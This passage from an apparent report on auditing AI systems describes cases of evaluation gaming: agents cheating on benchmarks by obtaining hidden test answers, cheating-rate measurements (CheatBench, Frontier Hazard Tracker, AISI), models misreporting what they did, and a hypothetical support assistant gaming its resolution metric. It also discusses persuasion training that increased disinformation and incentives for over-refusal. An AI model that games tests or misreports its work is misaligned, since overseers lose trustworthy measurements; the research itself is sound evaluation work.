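p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Two models, one 60% sure of its answer and the other 80% sure, would face these expected scores for answering:

| Required confidence t | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
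|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every row, so the first model should stop answering at a penalty of 3 and the second at a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 makes guessing pay above two-thirds confidence.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer that contains invented facts. They therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for invention will help while all the main ones reward it. They would rather state the required confidence in the instructions of existing tests, which would also give auditors a simple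 check. If a model answers only when it is at least 75% sure, and its confidence is accurate, at least 75% of the answers it attempts should be right. The auditor can repeat the test at other thresholds.

The arithmetic establishes an incentive, but it doesn't show how much honesty any particular model has lost. Some invented answers come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage would produce errors even with error-free text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. They also cite research in which later training on human feedback made models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. So an auditor who finds invented answers in a finished model can't assume that the scoring made them more frequent.

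Changing the score can change how often a model declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a model full credit for a right answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in the PopQA set and 27.5% of those in GPQA. On the PopQA questions it attempted, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before the training. On GPQA the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. Out of a hundred PopQA questions, the trained model therefore got about 18 right and 27 wrong, whereas the original rarely declined and got most of them wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

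Under this reward, declining never scores less than answering, so a model optimised only for this score could refuse every question. The trained model still attempted nearly half of PopQA, but an auditor would want to check for needless refusals. A smaller reward for declining avoids the problem. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns 0.3, answering has the higher expected score whenever the model is more than 30% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can cut wrong answers substantially without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. Admitting uncertainty is therefore at high risk when the score leaves it out, but it seems fairly easy to restore by rewarding it.

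### Variety

A lack of variety is visible only across many answers, so raters who each see one answer can't detect it. Suppose 55% of readers prefer a metaphor that compares time to a river, and 45% prefer one that compares it to a weaver. A model that maximises approval should use the river metaphor every time. Each rater sees one decent metaphor and has no reason to mark it down.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different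 models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

The study also suggests how training might cause this. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models. The two agreed less well on answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores such answers differently, optimisation will favour some of them for no good reason. But they did not test this explanation, and they list pretraining data and memorisation among the other possible causes.

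Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common anyway. They instead measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, so two answers can score high without sharing an idea. Some of the effect remains, because the original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

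Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that metaphors about time fall into two groups, river and weaver. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model identify what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. In answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. So the two-group description was wrong, but most answers did use the same image. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, so a model may be capable of more variety than its default answers show.

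Neither study collected a matching set of human answers or compared each model with its own reference model, so it is unclear whether optimisation reduced variety or the models were already repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't settled whether the effect is real. Pandey describes a recommendation system in which optimisation did appear to reduce variety. Its standard accuracy measures stayed good while it showed users increasingly repetitive content, and it took one to two weeks for a deliberate check of variety to confirm the problem. This account has the same limits as the one about clicks.

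### Honesty in front of an audience

A seller's false claim can win a customer who has no way to check it. Honesty is therefore at risk, because a system can score higher by being dishonest and raters can't tell when it is. El and Zou (2025) also point out in *Moloch's Bargain* that the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation typically falls on the public. The organisation responsible may face consequences only if a court finds it liable.

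El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidате biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing twenty characters, each of whom chose between two messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the characters preferred. A second method also taught it to predict their comments. Both models had instructions to remain truthful, and another language model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for misconduct.

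The second method produced these changes in the share of messages with each problem:

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
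| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports these as relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation, which makes some small changes sound large. With one message per test item, Qwen's product misrepresentations rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 pitches, a difference that could easily be chance. Its false social-media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. In a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, the only other change of at least two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference) is the fall in Llama's social-media disinformation. The remaining eight changes are all increases, which is some evidence of a real effect even though each is small.

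After training, Llama's posts won more of the simulated audience's votes, yet fewer of them contained disinformation, and the first training method had the same effect. Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while Qwen's rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, so the two models finished much closer together than they started. Perhaps the audience favoured a style with a certain amount of invention, and training moved both models towards it. El and Zou didn't test this, but if it is right, optimising for the same score could make one system more honest and another less so, depending on where each began.

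People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons with the original model's. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulation. El and Zou did not run the same test for the other tasks or for Qwen. Their training consisted of choosing between two messages, so it can't separate the effect of having a competitor from the ordinary effect of optimising for approval, and it provides little evidence about whether a crowded market would make matters worse.

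### Comparing the evidence

The strength of the evidence varies more than the number of criteria that each quality meets:

| Quality | Criteria met | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of convincing answers | Costly; raters can't see it in the time they have | Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs; Chandna and colleagues re-ran one experiment and did not find this | Weak and disputed |
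| Admitting uncertainty | Competes directly with the score | Kalai and colleagues show that most scoring rewards guessing; two training studies report fewer wrong answers when declining earns credit | Strong for the incentive, moderate for the remedy, little on the size of past losses |
| Variety | Invisible in a single answer; matters to readers as a group | Jiang and colleagues found very similar answers; Schaeffer and colleagues found that part of the similarity comes from answering the same request | Moderate for sameness, weak for optimisation as its cause |
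| Honesty towards an audience | Competes with the score; hard for the audience to check; the public bears the cost | El and Zou found mostly small increases in misconduct, one large increase and one decrease | Suggestive |
| Lasting value of recommended content | Shows only later | Pandey describes one ranking system | Anecdotal |

### The criteria applied to a customer-service assistant

An online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. The shop counts a ticket as resolved if the customer doesn't reply within seven days, and it releases whichever version resolves the most tickets. An auditor considers four unmeasured qualities: politeness, accuracy about refunds, readiness to hand a case to a human colleague, and care in checking customers' identities.

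Politeness is the unmeasured quality least at risk. It takes almost no effort, customers notice it at once, and a polite answer is at least as likely to resolve a customer's problem as a rude one.

The accuracy of refund information is much more at risk. The assistant has to look up the order and the shop's policy, which takes effort, and the customer can't tell at the time whether the answer is right. If the assistant promises a refund within ten working days and none arrives, the customer finds out after the ticket has counted as resolved.

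Handing a case over is easy, but it conflicts directly with the score because the assistant gets no credit for tickets that a colleague resolves. If it has a 10% chance of settling a difficult case, trying earns 0.1 of a ticket on average, while handing over earns nothing. The same arithmetic discourages a model from saying "I don't know". The pressure is strong even though only one of the five criteria applies, so an auditor shouldn't rank the qualities just by how many criteria they meet.

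Identity checks meet all five. They take extra messages and can leave a genuine customer's request unresolved. A customer who isn't asked for proof won't notice that a check is missing. Impostors are rare, and when one succeeds in redirecting a parcel, the loss falls on an account holder who took no part in the conversation. The impostor has no reason to write again, so the theft counts as a resolved ticket. If there are five such cases in 50,000 tickets, preventing all of them would lower the score by at most 0.01 percentage points.

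The auditor should begin with identity checks, then look at refunds and hand-overs. The auditor should also check the definition of "resolved", because a customer who gives up in frustration also stops replying. An assistant can therefore raise its score by wearing people down, which is reward hacking rather than neglect. Extending the window from seven days to thirty would catch many of the missing refunds, because those customers would reply to the original ticket, but not the stolen parcels, which the account holder would report in a new ticket.

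## What do automatic tests miss in software written by AI?

Software is one of the few fields where researchers have scored the same AI outputs with both automatic tests and a fuller human judgement. The judges are *maintainers*, the programmers responsible for a project. People propose changes to the project's code in *pull requests*, which a maintainer can send back for corrections or *merge* into the official version. Before merging, a maintainer considers many things the tests don't check, including whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

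### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The first comparison, in METR's *Research Update* (2025), was small. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent couldn't see the tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to merge.

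Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read. One didn't do its main job correctly despite passing every test. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work took.

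The 11 submissions that failed the tests had the same faults in documentation, formatting and readability at similar rates. If that held in a larger sample, an auditor could learn almost nothing about those qualities from a passing score. Four passing submissions are too few to establish this, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The pull requests covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without being told which changes were written by people. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so a good part of the decision depends on who is reviewing, and when. METR therefore divided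 each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with acceptable changes for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average the adjusted score was 24 points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as they rejected the human ones. They may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and that would make the adjusted gap too large. The gap also varied from 18 points in one project to 43 in another, so an auditor can't apply one project's correction factor to another.

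The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the code didn't solve the problem, it broke something else, or its quality was poor. Tests are supposed to catch the first two, so those rejections reveal measurement errors, whereas code quality is something the tests don't measure. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 supplied almost the same number of test-passing changes (61 and 60), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. A developer choosing between the two models on test scores alone would have missed that difference.

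These results don't establish hidden degradation, because neither study compared a model before and after training on tests. Code quality seems to have improved over time, and METR describes the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in quality. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only models that led the field at release.

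The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Maintainability and security

A maintainer who rejects hard-to-read code is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Researchers can test such predictions by having other programmers modify the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Borg and colleagues, which found no penalty when later developers worked on code that people had written with AI assistance.

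They also cite several studies that point the other way. One found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. Another found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. A third found that agents' code is overwritten or altered more often. This third result and the experiment's could both be right, because the experiment studied people working with an assistant and the third study looked at agents that write whole pull requests.

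There is less evidence about security. METR's reviewers recorded wrong behaviour, breakages and poor quality, but had no separate category for security. If a maintainer overlooked the database hole in the customer-lookup program, the program would count as acceptable, so a high acceptance rate would not rule out a high rate of successful attacks. The attack benchmark that Kadam cites is more direct evidence, because it doesn't rely on a reader spotting the flaw.

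### One model, three time horizons

METR's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which a model succeeds on 50% of attempts, where length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success rates against task lengths. The curve usually falls gradually, so a moderate change in what counts as success can change the horizon a lot.

METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified according to the tests, but only 8 minutes according to maintainers. The individual values are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 15-minute tasks according to the tests but only 40% according to maintainers, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (successes per failure)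 by 40%. The horizon is then 47 minutes by the tests and 9 minutes by the maintainers' judgments.

Cheating caused an even larger spread when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In some attempts, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

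METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at one long task, three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four pass by cheating. The table gives the success rate for this example under each counting rule, followed by METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
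|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This comes closest to measuring how often the model does the work as asked, which is what a user wants to know. It can understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating attempts as successes measures only how well the model obtains the score.

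The highest estimate, 270 hours, is also an extrapolation, since the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheats, since any it missed would count as legitimate successes under every rule.

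### What happens when firms adopt coding agents

METR's maintainers were paid to review each change carefully. A company may merge changes after much less scrutiny. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

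Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise reflects changes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues allowed for such changes and compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

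The study's two main indicators of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But merging had become a weaker check:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
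| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers did more work in total but much less per change.

A steady merge rate could mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was worse and reviewers let more through. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but someone has to notice the fault and choose to undo the change instead of patching it. He et al. estimate from their models that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times the baseline, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it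 with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but accept that their indicators miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

Evidence on review in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, reports that human reviewers made fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not AI wrote the code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments on average than human ones.

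That study also found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's. But at He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge. Merge speed is a poor guide to quality, because a quick merge may mean that the code is good, that the task was simple or that nobody read the code closely.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked what happened to software after code was merged into a project. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. AI tools increased *commits*, the small changes that programmers save as they work, by up to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and *releases*, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30%. The number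 of new apps rose across four large app marketplaces, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase.

The gap between commits and releases could occur even if the code were perfect. If people still have to review and release software, writing it faster produces a longer queue, which is the explanation Demirer and colleagues favour. Use of new apps may be flat because the extra apps are poor or because users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study is good evidence that counts of coding activity overstate how much software reaches users, but weak evidence about how good that software is.

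### How often do agents cheat?

Reward hacking also makes test scores misleading. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses past cases of reward hacking to identify eight recurring flaws in benchmark design. Two current projects try to measure how often agents cheat when they have the chance.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematics to board games. Each assignment makes clear that the user expects honest work, and most contain a planted clue that leads to forbidden help, such as another candidate's answer. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to use the forbidden material, even if the attempt fails, but not if it only finds the clue. The tenth category, sycophancy, instead measures how far a model shifts its estimates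 towards the user's views. The overall cheating rate is the average across the ten categories.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the other project, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The news site Fakti.bg reports its reward-hacking rates from 25 scenarios. For the same or closely related models, the two projects give these rates:

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
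| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (CheatBench), 5.2 (Tracker) | 46% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (CheatBench), GPT-6.2 Astra (Tracker) | 47% | 0.8% |

The first three models are the same version in both columns. Their rates are lower on the Tracker by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7, probably because its scenarios provoke less cheating or its rules count less behaviour as cheating. The gaps are far larger, about 11-fold and 59-fold, for Fable and Astra, the two models whose versions differ. Their developers may have reduced cheating between versions, but confirming that would require running both versions on the same test.

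The choice of tasks could also make a large difference to a model's measured cheating rate. In CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra cheated in every episode of routine computation and in none of the software tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every episode of professional office work but in only 2% of board games. If CheatBench had consisted only of software tasks, Astra's rate would have been 0% and Grok's 15%, instead of 47% and 78%.

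Small changes in wording also affect how often agents cheat. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs. Telling agents to do their own work also often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after that reminder. Fakti.bg doesn't describe the Tracker's instructions or scoring rules, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap comes from wording. The Tracker's lowest rate implies repeated attempts or partial scores, because one cheat in 25 single attempts would already be 4%.

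The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a third set of measurements, on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that the models did not reliably report what they had done, so an auditor can't depend on asking them.

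Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned. They also report that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity. This fits the idea that heavier training on scores encourages cheating, but newer models also differ in many other ways. In the software category, which is the most relevant to a coding agent, six of the nine agents cheated on 15% or fewer of the tasks. Those six could still write the insecure customer-lookup program, because that fault requires no cheating.

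## Is it enough to audit the quantities that are measured?

An auditor of a coding agent usually has thousands of test results and very few security reviews, so the tests would save a lot of work if they could stand in for the reviews. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. The outcomes they care about, such as survival, can take years to observe, so they often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead. This is a quicker measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that they expect to reflect the outcome.

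### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that the surrogate captures all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the *hazard*, the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. S is the history of the patient's surrogate up to time t, and Z is the treatment group. In words, once a doctor knows the surrogate's history, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, so λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t), and that the treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the outcome.

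For a coding agent, the "treatment" is training on the tests, the surrogate is the test result and the outcome might be security. The main requirement becomes

P(secure | passes the tests, which model wrote it) = P(secure | passes the tests)

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 passing programs from the reference model and 200 from the trained agent, and finds that 20 (10%) of the first group and 50 (25%) of the second are insecure. All 400 programs have the same test score, so training has affected security in a way that the tests don't capture. The tests are therefore not a valid surrogate for security.

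Few surrogates fully meet the requirement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. Some studies do report surrogates that meet it. According to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, relapses in the first year were a full surrogate for disability progression over two years in multiple sclerosis patients taking natalizumab.

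That study turned the criterion into four significance tests. The last checks whether the treatment's effect on disability stops being statistically significant after adjusting for relapses. This is a weaker condition than Prentice's equation, because an effect can lose significance in a trial that is too small. Similarly, an auditor who compared ten programs from each model would probably find no significant difference in security, but that would be little evidence that the models are equally secure.

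### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that these were associated with death from heart disease, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how this made irregular heartbeats a surrogate for cardiac death and led to the approval of such a drug.

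The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether the drugs saved lives. It admitted patients only if one of the drugs had already suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had improved in everyone who took part. The trial then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died, as Journal Watch (1991) reports.

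Neither more heart recordings nor most of the other things doctors routinely recorded would have revealed the harm. The two groups had similar numbers of non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* suggests why: arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as frequent on the drugs, but more often fatal. Likewise, if an agent's programs crash as often as before but each crash now destroys more data, an audit that counts crashes will not show the loss.

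The organisers of a follow-up trial of a third drug also stopped it early because more patients were dying, even though the drug suppressed the extra beats. But *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied CAST's result too widely, extending its warning about heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. So whether an audit finds a surrogate misleading or sound, the result may depend on who or what the audit examined.

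### How a better surrogate can mean a worse outcome

The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. Suppose a drug reduces the number of people with irregular heartbeats from 500 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000. The drug is also slightly toxic, which adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

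| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| People with irregular heartbeats | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths among them | 50 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| People with regular heartbeats | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (4%) | 81 (9%) |
| Total deaths | 70 | 96 |

Without its toxicity, the drug would have cut deaths from 70 to 46, but the toxicity raises them to 96. People with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die in both columns, so a researcher who looked at either column alone would think the surrogate was working well. The surrogate fails Prentice's criterion, because people with regular heartbeats have a 4% risk of death without the drug and a 9% risk with it.

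*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* calls this kind of toxicity a direct treatment effect, because it affects survival without acting through the surrogate. If the toxicity doesn't depend on how much the surrogate improves, patients with larger improvements may still do better, but if it grows in proportion to the improvement, even a large improvement may bring no benefit. The second case is more worrying for AI, because training harder on a score can raise the score while doing more damage elsewhere.

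The paradox means that a correlation between test results and security is not enough to show that training improved security. Programs that pass the tests could be more secure than those that fail, both before and after training, even if the agent's programs become less secure overall. The auditor has to compare the overall security of the agent's programs before and after training.

### Equal scores from different models

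Two models trained in the same way can still differ in qualities that their score doesn't measure. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on new examples of the same type.

Suppose every diseased scan in a hospital's records shows both a dark patch and a blurred edge. A model can identify the disease from either sign and get the same score. Which sign it uses may depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets where training starts. If another hospital's scanner blurs every edge, a model that looks for dark patches will still work, but one that looks for blurred edges will classify every scan as diseased.

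This differs from a better-known problem, in which a model scores higher by relying on a misleading sign. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the doctors' opinion, so any model that ignored them would have scored worse. In the scan example, a model scores just as well with the right sign as with the wrong one.

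D'Amour and colleagues tell the two problems apart by training several copies of a model that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then run a *stress test* on the copies to check behaviour that the ordinary score doesn't cover. If all the copies get worse by the same amount, the training task is probably at fault. If only some get worse, the process is underspecified. The researchers found underspecification in every application they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

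They use three types of stress test, which would also work on the customer-lookup program from the first section. A *stratified* test compares results between groups of cases, such as tasks that involve a database and tasks that don't. A *shifted* test changes the whole set of cases, for example by moving every task to a different database system. A *contrastive* test changes one detail of a single case, such as the customer's name from Smith to O'Brien. The safe program finds both customers. In the program that pastes the name into a database command, the apostrophe ends the name too early and the command fails, which reveals the security flaw.

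The study tested older models that classify or predict, so it doesn't show how much two training runs of a current coding agent would differ. It does give auditors a reason to examine the exact version that a developer will release. If the developer retrains the agent, the earlier security review may no longer apply, even if the test score is the same.

### Correcting a biased reward

Auditors also have to judge repairs. Suppose an audit finds that a reward model favours long answers, and the developer corrects this bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ask what evidence would show that the correction had worked.

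A common type of correction starts with an *audit set*, a fixed collection of requests and answers. The developer uses it to estimate how many points the reward model gives for each unit of length, after allowing for other features, and subtracts them:

corrected reward = original reward − g × length

where g is the estimate. On the audit set, the corrected reward no longer has any straight-line dependence on length, because the developer chose g to remove it. A check for length bias on the same set will therefore pass automatically. But the developer then trains a system on the corrected reward, and that system writes new answers that may look nothing like the ones in the set.

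Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing a system trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether any other *spurious* feature changed. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to true quality once the remaining features are known.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
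|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Bias moved elsewhere, neutral |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias moved elsewhere, harmful |

In a contaminated success, the correction does more good than harm, so a developer who measures only overall quality will not notice the side effect.

### What a fixed audit set can't show

Lamparth and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.9) that no score computed on the audit set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, moved bias and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

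The proof uses answers with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. True reward counts only quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit set, the features are uncorrelated. The developer then uses the reward to train four reference models, in which length correlates with the other features.

In this set-up, a reward for length also moves the average of every feature that correlates with length, by an amount equal to the correlation (if the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a strength of 1). Taking the reward away reverses that movement:

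| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved elsewhere, harmful |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When a model stops earning points for length, it improves if its longer answers tend to be worse and gets worse if they tend to be better. The audit set contains the same answers and the same three rewards (original, corrected and true) in all four rows, so any calculation on it gives the same result for each row. That includes how often the reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one, the measure that the main reward-model benchmarks report.

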